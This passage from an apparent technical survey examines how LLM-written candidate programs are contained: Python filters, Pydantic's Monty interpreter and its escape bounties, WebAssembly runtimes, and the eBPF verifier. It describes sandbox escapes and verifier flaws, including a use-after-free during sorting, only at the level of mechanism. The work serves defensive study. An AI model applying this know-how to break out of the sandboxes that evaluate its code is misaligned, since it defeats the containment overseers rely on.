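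Ribbens had conceded nine years earlier that a bug of this kind would be fatal. It also means that a filter's maintainers have to review each new Python release. If the filter refuses unknown syntax-tree node types by default, new syntax stays blocked until someone permits it. But a new attribute on an existing object, such as the one on Python's error objects, needs no new syntax, so this default doesn't block it.

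### n8n and smolagents

n8n, a tool for automating business workflows, lets users include Python steps. It ran them in Pyodide, a version of CPython compiled to WebAssembly. CVE-2025-68668, published in December 2025 with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, let a logged-in user who could edit workflows run commands on the host with n8n's own permissions. Such an account often has access to keys for many other services, because connecting services is what n8n does. Version 2.0 replaced Pyodide by default with ordinary Python in a separate component called a task runner.

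The replacement also checked the code, and in January 2026 the security company JFrog reported a way around those checks, CVE-2026-0863. The attack combined string formatting with exception handling, two features that had already caused problems for RestrictedPython. If the task runner was set to run in internal mode, an attacker could take over the whole n8n installation. In external mode, the attacker's code ran in a separate container, which greatly reduced the damage.

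Hugging Face's smolagents library, whose AI agents act by writing Python, has a local executor that walks through the code's syntax tree and carries out each operation itself, rather than passing the code to CPython to run directly. The executor permits only listed imports and counts operations to stop endless loops. But the values it works with are still ordinary CPython objects, with all their links to the rest of the process.

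Two advisories in 2025 reported escapes from this executor. In CVE-2025-5120, an attacker could use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code. CVE-2025-9959 concerned incomplete checks on double-underscore attributes. Hugging Face repaired both, but warns in its documentation that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and offers containers and remote sandboxes for stronger isolation. Its documentation also gives the example of a program that, without escaping, uses a permitted image library to fill the disk with thousands of large pictures.

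Descriptions of these flaws and many programs that demonstrate them are public. An LLM trained on public code may therefore be able to reproduce escapes that a genetic algorithm would be very unlikely to assemble by chance.

### Four filters from 2026

Developers have kept building such filters for LLM-generated code. In *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), an LLM writes short Python functions that measure properties of DNA and RNA sequences. In one mode, it runs a small code search, receiving feedback on how useful its earlier functions were and proposing better ones over five rounds. The prompts include rows of the user's data, so the researchers worried that a malicious data file could lead the model to write harmful code.

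SeqMaestro allows imports only from a short list. It rejects attributes whose names begin with two underscores and any reference to open, eval, exec, compile or getattr. Banning only calls to these functions would be weaker, since a program could give one of them another name and call it by that name. Only imports and function definitions may appear at the top level of the file. The code then runs with a minimal set of built-in functions.

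SeqMaestro compiles the same tree it inspected and never parses the text a second time, so the program it runs is the program it checked. If a system checks one representation and runs another, an attacker can hide something in any difference between the two.

Saveliev and colleagues say these checks make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that a patient adversary is "stopped only by isolating the process", which they did not attempt. The filter also applies only to the generated functions, not to the rest of the system. In their experiments, an agent with a command line and file access ran the analysis and could write its own code.

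In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have an LLM write short programs that query drug databases. Their filter rejects while loops, class definitions and several other node types, and allows only four imports, for JSON data, mathematics, text patterns and statistics. The program reaches each database through a proxy, an intermediary object that rejects requests for double-underscore attributes. This blocks the path from the database object to the rest of the process. As described in the paper, however, the proxy doesn't cover the numbers and lists that a program creates itself, which also have links to their types.

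DrugClaw also uses an operating system alarm signal to interrupt any program that runs too long. Python normally handles such signals between its own instructions, so a long call to a built-in function can delay the interruption. An evaluator outside the process could kill the program without waiting for the call to finish.

The bank Capital One developed STELP, the most configurable of these filters (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026). The user lists the permitted node types, built-in functions, libraries and outside tools. STELP checks the program's syntax tree against these lists, then runs the program one statement at a time, enforcing further limits as it goes. In the configuration tested in the paper, these limits included 100,000 loop iterations and 200 milliseconds of running time. Calls to outside tools go through a separate service and have their own time limits.

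*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) applies a filter in a full code search, where the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly rewrites a harness, the Python program that prepares an LLM's prompts and processes its replies. The filter relies mainly on a deny-list of imports, function calls and attributes, with different rules for different tasks. For mathematics, it permits eval and compile so that harnesses can calculate expressions. This weakens the filter considerably, because a program can build the text it passes to eval while it runs, and a check of the original syntax tree doesn't cover that text. A small calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic would serve the purpose with much less risk.

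| Design | What it permits | Permissions or refusals | What stands behind the filter | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqMaestro | Functions with a few imports and minimal built-ins | Permissions for imports and built-ins; refusals for other names | No process isolation | Counts discarded functions |
| DrugClaw | Short programs with four imports and listed built-ins | Permissions for imports and built-ins; refusals for node types | Proxy and time limit | Rejects under 1 percent of generated programs |
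| STELP | Whatever node types, functions, libraries and tools the user lists | Mostly permissions, plus a few refusals | Limits on loops, depth and time; separate service for tools | Blocked all 470 unsafe samples; allowed 98.1 percent of 164 safe ones |
| MoMHa | Python harnesses that avoid the banned operations | Mostly refusals, relaxed for mathematics | Limits on time and LLM use; empty environment | About 30 percent of proposals pass the filter and three other checks |

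These rates measure different things. DrugClaw's low rejection rate suggests that a cooperative model rarely goes outside the permitted language, so the filter limits its work very little. The rate provides no evidence about how many harmful programs would get through.

MoMHa's figure of 30 percent also includes a trial run, a preliminary evaluation and a minimum score. Mukherjee and Tanjim report a perfect score of 1.00 for the structural safety of their programs, but they calculated it with essentially the same checks that decide which programs may run, so the result holds by construction, as they acknowledge. The empty environment is more useful because it withholds any stored keys. Each program also starts in the directory for temporary files, but this confines it no better than a HELIX worktree would.

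Shinde and colleagues tested STELP directly on harmful programs. Their safe samples were the reference solutions to the 164 problems that OpenAI had written for Codex. An LLM then inserted faults into these solutions, such as endless loops, file access and code that runs other code, and people removed the versions that had come out wrong. STELP blocked all 470 of the resulting harmful programs and allowed 98.1 percent of the safe ones. CodeShield, a tool from Meta that mainly looks for known patterns, blocked 68 percent of the harmful programs and allowed 93 percent of the safe ones.

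The result favours allow-lists, but STELP would probably refuse more safe programs on a new task. The researchers configured it by hand with the minimum permissions that the safe samples needed, then used the same samples to measure how often it allowed safe programs. Of the 470 blocked programs, 311 called a function that wasn't on the list and 70 contained an obvious endless loop. Another 30 stopped with ordinary errors, such as a missing dictionary key or a division by zero, and many of these would presumably have stopped in unfiltered Python too.

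The inserted faults were common programming weaknesses, not attempts to escape from STELP by someone who knew how it worked. The tested configuration permits Python's string module, which was involved in two of RestrictedPython's advisories. Whether that matters depends on how STELP carries out calls to the module, and the samples weren't designed to test this. Even for new programs of the same kind, no misses in 470 samples is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

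### What filters do well

Filters add little running time. STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds across 262 test programs. The average was 4.9 milliseconds because a few programs slowed down much more, by up to 520 milliseconds. At that average, checking Dyachenko's 1.6 million programs one after another would take a little over two hours, whereas starting a Firecracker virtual machine for each would take 67 hours. STELP would be less suitable for candidates that calculate for minutes, since it adds work to every statement and loop. A filter that only inspects the syntax tree, as Google Cloud suggests, adds no work once the program is running.

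Filters also catch accidental errors before a full evaluation begins. Mukherjee and Tanjim examined an earlier search system on seven tasks, and on two of them every program it produced failed to parse. A parser can detect this almost immediately, without the LLM calls that a full evaluation needs. Similarly, a sudden rise in SeqMaestro's count of discarded functions shows the user that a prompt has started to produce unusable code.

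A filter's error messages can help the model repair its program. STELP passes its diagnosis to a second LLM, which explains the problem to the one writing the code. Shinde and colleagues report that 90.2 percent of samples reached an acceptable version in fewer than two retries, while 8 percent needed more than ten. An operating system that kills a process for a forbidden system call gives the model much less information about what to fix. DrugClaw has a simpler approach: it runs a fixed database query whenever a generated program fails, so the user still gets an answer.

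This educational role is an old idea. In a discussion after the challenge in Stinner (2010), in *Challenge*, one participant supposed that Google used a Python sandbox mainly to tell users what they could do, and relied on the operating system for security. Google Cloud's gates for AlphaEvolve similarly filter each candidate before running it in isolation.

If the model is trying to escape, each detailed error message shows it a little more about what the filter blocks, and in a code search it may receive thousands of them. The evaluator could explain ordinary mistakes, such as a missing library, but give no reason when it discards a program that tries to access the interpreter's internals.

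## Monty: a Python interpreter that starts with no access to the host

In early 2026, the software company Pydantic released Monty, a new interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust and intended for running LLM-written code. Monty leaves out CPython's dangerous functions, whereas filters on CPython leave them in memory and try to keep the candidate away from them. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, Monty compiles each program to its own simple instructions and executes them without CPython or any C library.

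Unlike the smolagents executor, Monty doesn't use CPython's objects. A program can follow every reference from an object such as the number 3 without reaching a function that reads the disk, because the interpreter has no such function. If a program calls `open`, Monty pauses it and passes the request to the host, which refuses unless the designer has set it up to handle the call.

Pydantic argues that starting with a full system and restricting it is "working backwards". A designer who misses a feature when restricting a full interpreter leaves a way to escape, whereas a feature forgotten when starting from nothing makes the program stop with an error.

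The drawback is that Monty supports only part of Python. When the programmer Simon Willison tried an early version, it didn't support classes. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) didn't think this mattered much, because an LLM can read the error message and try another approach. Pydantic's founder, Samuel Colvin, told the podcast Talk Python that he was amazed how little LLMs need classes. Monty now supports classes, but it still can't load third-party packages, which rules out candidates that need NumPy or a GPU.

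### Ambient authority and object capabilities

An ordinary process has ambient authority, so it can open any file its user may read just by giving the file's name. Under the object-capability principle, a program can affect something only through a reference to an object that represents it, and having the reference is the permission. The program can't make a reference out of text or a number. It must receive the reference at the start, get it from an object it already holds, or create the object itself. A designer can therefore work out what a program could reach by following references, much as the check on Montana's types follows result types.

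According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a Monty program that has received nothing from the host can't read a file or an environment variable, open a network connection or start another process. By default, it can still read the clock and get random numbers from the operating system. The designer can freeze the clock and fix the random-number generator's seed. A candidate could then use random numbers and still get the same score each time, whereas EVE banned Python's random-number module to make its results repeatable.

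The designer can also give the program access to a directory. Monty's file-system component opens the directory once and carries out every later operation relative to it, so a path containing ".." can't reach files outside it.

### One call to the host and back

An example in the documentation is the one-line program `get_price('B2') * 2`. The host supplies `get_price`, which looks up a product in a small table.

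1. Monty doesn't recognise the name `get_price`, so it looks for it among the functions that the host has supplied.
2. It pauses the program and sends the host the function's name and the argument `'B2'`.
3. The host runs the function as ordinary code, with all the rights of the host process, and gets 12.
4. Monty resumes the program with 12 as the value of the call, doubles it and returns 24.

The program receives a number and never has access to the table.

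The designer controls what the candidate can do by choosing which functions to supply and by making each function check its arguments on every call. The host can also inspect the name and arguments of each paused call before answering it. Monty itself doesn't check whether a call is safe, so if the designer supplies a function that reads any path it receives, the candidate can read every file that the host process can. Pydantic warns about this case and says it can't guarantee that what users supply is safe.

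Stinner's pysandbox couldn't safely pass arbitrary objects to the program inside. Monty requires the designer to wrap each host object and list the attributes and methods that the program may use, and the lists start empty. In one example, a program can read an account's balance and withdraw money but can't close the account. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the designer has arranged to wrap that object too. This prevents a candidate from using an approved object to reach one that nobody considered, which is how programs escaped from filtered CPython.

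Supplied functions can still be unsafe in combination, for example if one reads customer records and another sends email, but the designer has far fewer combinations to examine. What a candidate does between calls should affect only its own memory, so five supplied functions make ten pairs to check, compared with 48,516 pairs for the system calls that *Klear-CodeTest* permits to Python.

Monty can also limit time and memory. With a memory limit set, it rejects a trillion-character string before trying to allocate the space, according to Pydantic's *Monty*. The same limit should stop the forty squarings. Willison (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code examine a later version, and the limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised. The time and memory limits are off until the designer sets them, however. The execution clock also stops while a candidate waits for the host,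 so the candidate could keep the host busy with many quick calls unless the designer limits their number.

Monty's memory may be corrupted after a program hits a limit, and later code in the same session may still appear to succeed. A code search should start a new session for every candidate, or one candidate's failure could change the next one's score.

### The bounty of April 2026

On 20 April 2026, *Hack Monty* (Colvin, 2026) offered $5,000 to anyone who could escape from Monty on a public server and read a secret stored outside the sandbox. The server ran whatever Python people sent it.

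*Hack Monty - Postmortem* (Hewitt, 2026) reports almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, and 65 submissions to the bounty form. That is an average of more than 2,000 requests per address, so much of the probing was probably automated. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs won the bounty less than 48 hours after the launch. He made the server run his own instructions, which read the secret from an environment variable.

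Stanislav Fort of the company AISLE received $300 for a weakness in the server's simulated file system. The weakness wasn't enough to reveal the secret, and was probably the fault that Pydantic described in an update during the contest. Someone had written to the path of the secret file, and other people then read that text and thought they had won. Colvin had misused the file-system component, which he wrote, and blamed its confusing interface. This didn't endanger the host, but in a code search it would let one candidate leave data for another, as could happen in a reused virtual machine.

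### How two faults met in a sort

Rust prevents most memory errors by checking a program before it runs. It allows a piece of data to have many readers or one writer, but not both at once. This rule is awkward for a Python interpreter because Python objects refer to one another freely. In the simplest design, changing one list would require exclusive access to every object in the program, so Monty couldn't copy items from one list to another.

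Rust has standard ways around the problem, but Pydantic judged that they would make Monty slower and its code more complicated. It wrote its own solution using `unsafe` blocks, where the programmer must ensure that the code meets conditions the compiler can't check. The solution depended on an object keeping its type while Monty was using it. The developers documented their assumptions and tested the code with Miri, a tool that looks for errors in unsafe Rust, but they didn't allow for a mistake in Monty's own memory collector.

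Monty normally counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. This doesn't work for two lists that contain each other, because each keeps the other's count above zero. A collector therefore starts from a set of objects known to be in use, called roots, follows their references, and frees everything it doesn't reach. If an object in use is missing from the roots, the collector may free it too early.

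A list was missing from the roots while Monty was sorting it. Python's sort can take a key function, supplied by the program, which the interpreter calls to decide how to rank each item, for example by length. A carefully written key function could make the collector run during the sort and free the list. Data chosen by the attacker then took the list's place, and Monty went on treating that data as a list. This is a use after free, a classic way to make a process run an attacker's instructions.

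Hewitt says that either fault would have been much less serious alone. The collector's mistake by itself would probably have made Monty shut down or give wrong results, and the assumption behind the `unsafe` code would have held if the collector had been correct.

Every step, including sorting with a key function, was a permitted operation. Monty was designed so that no combination of its permitted operations could read an environment variable. But what those operations can do together depends on how the interpreter actually behaves, and checking the list of operations would not have revealed that a sort could free the list it was sorting. Pydantic's developers missed the fault even though they had read and tested the interpreter, the two checks Ray cited when he argued that Tierra's users need to trust only one program.

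### The repair and the later rounds

Version 0.0.16 added every object that the `unsafe` code depended on to the roots. The developers also reviewed the other `unsafe` blocks, and Hewitt is confident that no more memory-safety faults remain. He concedes that the collector's design doesn't by itself prevent someone from leaving out a root again. Anyone who adds an operation that calls back into the candidate's code has to remember to protect the objects that the operation is using.

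The second round opened on 30 May 2026 with a prize of $10,000. Hugging Face and Prefect helped to fund it (Colvin, 2026, *Hack Monty 2*). According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped or read either of the two secrets, and Pydantic paid nothing. Participants did report crashes and gaps in the resource limits.

This is better evidence than the first round's, but Pydantic doesn't say how many people took part or how hard they tried. The prize was small compared with the $1 million Vercel set aside for its contest. A third round ran through August with up to $20,000 on offer. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, a product page from November 2026, mentions that round without giving a result.

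### What the timings measure

Pydantic's main speed comparison measures the time taken to start a new sandbox and then run ten short commands in it, as its *Comparison to Alternatives* explains. On the same machine, Monty took 1.2 milliseconds, CPython compiled to WebAssembly took 200, and Docker took 900.

The test favours Monty in two ways. Its pool of worker processes is already open, while the others start from nothing. Monty also keeps the results of earlier commands, while the Docker and WebAssembly setups restart Python for each command and repeat all the previous ones. That is a reasonable test for an AI agent that works in small steps, but a code search usually runs each candidate once, so the time to start a new sandbox is more relevant. By that measure, Monty is about 20 times faster than WebAssembly, rather than about 170.

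The last column applies Pydantic's start-up times to the 1.6 million programs in one of Dyachenko's searches, run one after another.

| Sandbox | New sandbox | New sandbox and ten commands | 1.6 million new sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, pool already open | 0.8 ms | 1.2 ms | 21 minutes |
| Monty, new pool | 5 ms | 5 ms | 2.2 hours |
| CPython in WebAssembly | 16 ms | 200 ms | 7 hours |
| Docker | 195 ms | 900 ms | 87 hours |

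The first row assumes that the pool has been idle for a second before each request, as it might be while an agent waits for its LLM. Without the pause, Monty takes only 0.04 milliseconds. By default, Monty replaces a worker process only after 1,000 sessions, so a candidate that took over a worker could see or alter its later sessions. Pydantic recommends replacing the worker after every session when users don't trust one another. The same advice suits a code search, and the time would then be closer to that in the second row.

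All these tests used very short programs, so they don't measure how quickly Monty runs a long calculation, which could matter more than the start-up time.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust. A program in this format, called a module, runs inside another program, the runtime. As Morph's *WebAssembly Sandbox* (2026) explains, the module can read and write only its own block of memory. It can't open files or use the network unless the runtime supplies functions for doing so.

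The separate memory limits the damage from bugs as well as from malicious code. If a bug in CPython lets a candidate overwrite the wrong data, the candidate may take control of the interpreter, but it can still change only the WebAssembly module's memory. A designer can therefore keep nearly all of Python and rely on the runtime to contain the candidate. In Pydantic's tests, CPython compiled to WebAssembly could access only the directories and environment variables that the host had made available, and it could not make network connections or start processes. Packages that include C code, such as NumPy, need a special build.

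Some runtimes can also meter execution. Wasmtime, which Pydantic used for its tests, can give a module a fixed amount of "fuel", deduct from it as instructions run, and stop the module when the fuel is gone. Unlike a time limit, this doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. It also avoids the flaw that let the forty squarings through a step budget, because when CPython multiplies two very large numbers inside WebAssembly, the multiplication takes many small instructions, and the runtime counts them.

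All this depends on the runtime being correct. A runtime usually translates the module into the processor's own instructions, and a mistake in the translation can break the module's isolation. Wasmtime's developers fixed one such bug, CVE-2023-26489, in 2023. On common desktop and server processors, Wasmtime could calculate a memory address wrongly, so a malicious module could read or write memory outside its own block.

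### One sandbox inside another

Willison compiled Monty to WebAssembly in February 2026 and called the result a "sandbox-in-a-sandbox". A candidate that exploited a fault like the one in Monty's sort would then control only a WebAssembly module, and would need a second fault, in the WebAssembly runtime, to reach the host. The secret from the first bounty, which was in an environment variable, would also have been out of reach unless the host had passed that variable to the module.

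The inner sandbox is still useful because it offers finer control. WebAssembly can keep a module away from a database, but it doesn't work at the level of Python objects, so it can't enforce a rule that a program may read an account's balance but not close the account. The outer sandbox can't correct a bad permission. If the host supplies a function that deletes any file by name, a candidate can use it through both layers. A candidate that takes over the interpreter can also make calls to the host that Monty would never have produced, so the host must treat every message from inside the sandbox as untrusted.

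Two layers of isolation failed together in Pydantic's earlier tool, mcp-run-python, which ran Python in Pyodide, inside the JavaScript runtime Deno. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes a critical flaw in the inner layer that let Python code use Pyodide's link to JavaScript to alter the surrounding environment. Deno should have limited the damage, but according to OSV's *MCP Run Python Deno Sandbox Misconfiguration Allows SSRF Attacks via Localhost Access*, its settings let the code contact services on the host machine that were meant only for local use.

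### Whether a full sandbox is necessary

Pydantic announced Monty with the claim that "you probably don't need a full sandbox". Most code that an agent writes is short and calls a few tools, so a container with a full operating system provides far more than it needs. A hosted service also adds a bill and an outside supplier. Containers take longer to start than Monty, whose first version ran inside the application's own process and started in a few microseconds.

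Prefect, whose FastMCP software runs Monty by default, likes the speed but warns in its statement for the second bounty: "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise." An interpreter in the application's process shares that process's memory, keys and permissions. A single memory fault can expose all of them, whereas a candidate program that breaks out of CPython in a container must still escape the container.

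Pydantic has since moved partway towards Prefect's position. The Python package now runs Monty in separate worker processes, which start without the application's environment variables. Pydantic (2026) says that "your process is never at risk", which is fair for crashes but too strong for escapes, because a worker still has the application's rights on the machine, as Pydantic acknowledges in its comparison. A candidate that took over a worker could therefore read the application's files. For stronger protection, Pydantic sells a server that runs the workers in a container away from the application. It also recommends containers or virtual machines for agents that install packages or run build tools.

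For code search, Monty suits small functions. In FunSearch's cap set problem, an evaluator could keep the skeleton and the scoring code in its own process and run only the evolved priority function in Monty. The function could then not replace the scoring code, which it can do when both are part of one Python program. In eight dimensions, sending the 6,561 points to Monty one at a time would add roughly a quarter of a second per candidate, at Pydantic's rate of about 0.04 milliseconds per command. Sending them as a single list would avoid most of that delay. If the worker ran in a container with no network connection, a candidate would need more than a fault in the interpreter to reach the host.

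## PolicySmith and eBPF: evolved policies admitted to the Linux kernel by a verifier

PolicySmith uses code search to write policies, the short rules a computer system follows to decide things like what to keep in memory or how fast to send data. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used it to write policies for web caches and network traffic.

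The network policies ran inside the Linux kernel. Containers and gVisor restrict a process's access to the kernel, so they don't protect against code running inside it, where a bug can crash the whole machine. Linux accepts outside programs into the kernel if they are written in eBPF, the restricted language used for the Codex sandbox's firewall rules, and if its verifier can prove them safe.

### How PolicySmith generates and checks a policy

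The user supplies a template, a checker and an evaluator. The template names the function to write, the data it may use, and rules such as a ban on floating-point arithmetic. An LLM writes the function, the checker rejects versions that break the rules, and the evaluator scores the rest.

For caches, the LLM wrote a function that assigns each stored object a priority, and the cache discarded the object with the lowest priority. In each round, the LLM was shown the two best versions so far and wrote 25 new ones, for a total of 500 over a 20-round search. Dwivedula and colleagues ran eight searches in a simulator, each scored on a different recording of real requests. The best policy from each search matched or beat 14 existing policies on the recording used in that search, and one beat all 14 policies on 9 of the 14 recordings from Microsoft's servers. The LLM calls for all eight searches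 cost about $7.

The kernel experiment concerned congestion control policies, which adjust a sender's congestion window as acknowledgements arrive or packets go missing. The window is the amount of unacknowledged data the sender may have in transit. Linux requires each policy to provide five functions. The LLM wrote only the function that sets the window, and a fixed kernel module supplied the other four. Whenever Linux called the module's control function, the generated eBPF program also ran, calculated a new window, and wrote it to a table.

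The researchers generated 100 candidates. The verifier accepted 63 at the first attempt and 19 more after the LLM was given the error messages and tried again. The most common faults were floating-point arithmetic and division without a check for zero. The cache policies only had to compile, and 92 percent did so at the first attempt.

The accepted policies then ran on one emulated 12-megabit-per-second link with a 20-millisecond delay. They used 23 to 98 percent of the link's capacity and caused average queueing delays of 2 to 40 milliseconds. The paper reports no further rounds of search and no comparison with Linux's own congestion policies. The results are good evidence that an LLM can write code the kernel will accept, but they don't show that search finds better congestion policies.

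### What eBPF allows

An eBPF program uses eleven 64-bit registers, a small stack, and tables called maps, which it can share with ordinary programs. Before Linux runs the program, the verifier goes through it one instruction at a time and records what each register and stack slot could contain.

The verifier requires every run of a program to end. Early versions rejected all loops, while current ones accept a loop if they can follow it to its exit within a fixed number of instructions. This limit applies to the instructions the verifier examines before the program runs, unlike an interpreter's step limit, which counts the instructions executed.

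According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier tracks a type for each register. Register 1 starts with a pointer to the program's input, and copying it to register 2 copies the type too. Adding that pointer to itself produces a plain number, which the program can't use as an address. The program can't read a register before writing to it, and it must check that a map lookup found something before using the result. Each function in Montana's typed trees had fixed types, but the eBPF verifier works out register types afresh after every instruction, because a register can hold a pointer at one moment and a number the next.

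An eBPF program can calculate and use its permitted memory, but it has to call helper functions provided by the kernel to do anything else. Each program type has its own allow-list of helpers, so a packet filter may have a completely different list from a tracing program. The verifier checks that the arguments passed to a helper are valid, but the kernel's developers decide whether the helper is safe to offer.

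The choice of program type therefore matters. PolicySmith runs its candidates as probes, a type meant for tracing the kernel, and Linux normally lets probes call a helper that can read almost any kernel memory. A candidate could pass the verifier and still use this helper to copy kernel data into a map. A congestion policy doesn't need the helper, so PolicySmith's checker could reject any candidate that calls it.

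### Checking one memory access

The following steps simplify an example from the Linux kernel documentation. The program reads a byte from a network packet, multiplies it by 14, and uses the result to find another byte in the same packet.

| Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|
| Read one byte into a register | The value is between 0 and 255 |
| Multiply it by 14 | The value is between 0 and 3,570, and even |
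| Add it to the pointer to the packet's start | The pointer is up to 3,570 bytes further on |
| Add 8 to a copy of the pointer, and exit if the copy is past the packet's end | If the program continues, the 8 bytes from the pointer are inside the packet |
| Read the byte 4 places after the pointer | Permitted, because that byte is one of the 8 |

Without the comparison in the fourth step, the verifier would reject the program, because the packet's length is unknown at verification time. A buffer of known size can make the comparison unnecessary. For example, an offset of at most 3,570 is always inside a 4,096-byte buffer. With a 2,048-byte buffer, the program would have to check that the offset was below 2,048 before reading, and the verifier would then narrow the offset's range on the path where the check succeeds.

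The verifier follows both sides of a branch unless it can determine which one the program will take. Twenty independent branches in a row produce over a million paths. To save work, the verifier compares its current record with earlier ones and stops following a path if it has already accepted the same instruction with a record that covers every possibility in the current one.

### A safe program that the verifier refuses

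Because of Rice's theorem, a verifier that never admits an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example that writes two records, one after the other, into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first record takes up *s* bytes, where *s* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *s* and may use at most the 800 − *s* bytes that remain, so it can never go past the end:

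*s* + (800 − *s*) = 800

The verifier tracks the starting point and the length separately, so it records that each lies between 0 and 800 but not that one gets smaller as the other gets larger. When it adds the two ranges, the end could be anywhere from 0 to 1,600, and the verifier rejects the program.

The verifier regularly rejects safe programs written by people. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to get eBPF programs past the verifier, and found that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 of these changes, developers had split programs into smaller ones. In a code search, such rejections favour programs that the verifier can easily prove safe.

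The error messages can also mislead an LLM that is trying to repair its code. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) notes that the message marks where checking stopped, which can be far from where the program lost the proof it needed. In the 800-byte example, the verifier reports the error at the second write, but it stopped tracking how the two numbers were related earlier, at the subtraction.

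*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways LLMs fail at this task. Some add redundant checks until the program is slow or too complex to verify, and others delete the program's core logic. MorphSched therefore keeps every version it has tried, returns to an earlier one when errors accumulate, and tells the LLM which approach failed.

The verifier may also reject a safe program because it examines code that can never run. Suppose a register must hold 15, and the program jumps if the value is at most 10. An older verifier kept two records of the register, a range of 0 to 15 and the known bits of 15. It checked the jump condition against only the range, so it treated the jump as possible and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. Combining that range with the known bits then gave an invalid range, with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier discarded all its information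 about the register and could then reject the program for a fault in the impossible branch.

Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) report in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* that faults of this kind persisted for more than three years. In one incident, after a machine restarted, the kernel rejected valid programs from Cilium, which manages container networking, and a whole cluster lost its connections. Their remedy tests whether the verifier's records have any value in common. For example, given the range 5 to 11 and the set {4, 12}, it finds that 5 is not in the set and that the next member, 12, is outside the range. No value fits both, so the verifier can skip the branch. The full check added 1.48 percent to the verifier's work on average, and Linux has adopted the function that finds the next member.

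### Letting a program bring its own proof

Two research systems let the program's owner supply the missing proof. When the verifier can't establish that an access is safe, it writes down the conditions under which the access would go wrong. For the 800-byte buffer, they are:

0 ≤ *s* ≤ 800 and *s* + (800 − *s*) > 800

An ordinary program outside the kernel then searches for a proof that the two can't both be true. Here the two *s* terms cancel and leave 800 > 800, which is false. The actual proof takes 33 steps, 20 of which handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Finding a proof can take a lot of computation, but the kernel only has to check each step.

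Users also have to trust the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing checker of about 5,000 lines, including steps that it accepted without checking, and showed that forged proofs could get arbitrary unsafe programs into the kernel. This would be a serious weakness in a code search, where the LLM or its tools might supply both the program and the proof.

Their replacement, Keel, is mathematically proven to accept only valid proofs. It ran 1.3 times as fast as the old checker and accepted 16 valid proofs that the old checker had rejected. The guarantee still depends on the eBPF verifier generating the correct conditions and the C compiler translating Keel correctly.

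### False bounds

The verifier can also accept unsafe programs. In CVE-2021-3490, after an AND, OR or XOR operation on the lower 32 bits of a register, the verifier could record bounds that didn't include the register's real value. The check against the buffer's size worked as designed but relied on these incorrect bounds, so a program could read and write kernel memory outside the buffer and potentially take over the machine. The kernel's developers fixed the rules that update the bounds.

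*eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) describes a related fault in the verifier's rules for types, where the recorded value of a register differed by 1 from its real value, which was 1. Further permitted arithmetic can enlarge this error, making the combination of permitted instructions unsafe.

Vishwanathan and colleagues report that the Agni project has proved the verifier's rules for arithmetic and jumps correct in kernels up to a test version of Linux 7.1. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) introduces a method of tracking known bits through a multiplication, which Linux adopted in version 6.18. These proofs make another error like CVE-2021-3490 less likely, though they don't cover the whole verifier.

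They also don't cover the compiler that turns approved eBPF instructions into machine code. *eBPF Security in the Wild* reports a fault in which the compiled code behaved differently from the program the verifier had approved, and a test involving division by zero crashed the kernel. A better verifier can't prevent such an error, because it doesn't examine the compiled code.

### Speculative execution

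Even when the verifier and the compiler are both correct, the processor may do more than the proof describes. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache that a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

If a program reads an array only after checking the index against the array's length, the verifier correctly proves that the program never obtains a value from outside the array. But the processor may begin an out-of-range read before the check has finished, and the traces left by that read can reveal the value. When Google's Project Zero published the Spectre attacks in January 2018, one of its demonstrations used eBPF to read kernel memory this way.

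Linux's developers responded by making certain reads harmless even after a wrong guess. For an array of ten elements, the kernel sets aside room for 16 and keeps only the lowest four bits of the index, so any read stays within those 16 places. This protection was incomplete because a wrong guess could also send the processor down a path the verifier had ruled out as impossible (CVE-2021-33624). The verifier now checks those paths too.

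The developers also restricted who may load eBPF programs, and since late 2021 Linux's default build settings have allowed only privileged users to do so. If an administrator lets other users load programs, the verifier applies stricter rules to those programs. For example, the "secure" mode described in the Linux kernel documentation rejects all pointer arithmetic.

Restricting eBPF loading to privileged users gives less protection during code search, because the restriction relies on those users trusting the programs they load. An evaluator that tests kernel policies needs this privilege, and it loads programs that nobody has read. Linux also omits many of its defences against speculative-execution attacks when a privileged user loads the program. The evaluator should therefore load candidates into the kernel of a disposable virtual machine that contains no secrets.

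### Generated schedulers

Recent searches have gone beyond PolicySmith by generating complete schedulers, which decide which task a processor runs next. Since version 6.12, Linux has accepted schedulers written in eBPF through a facility called sched_ext.

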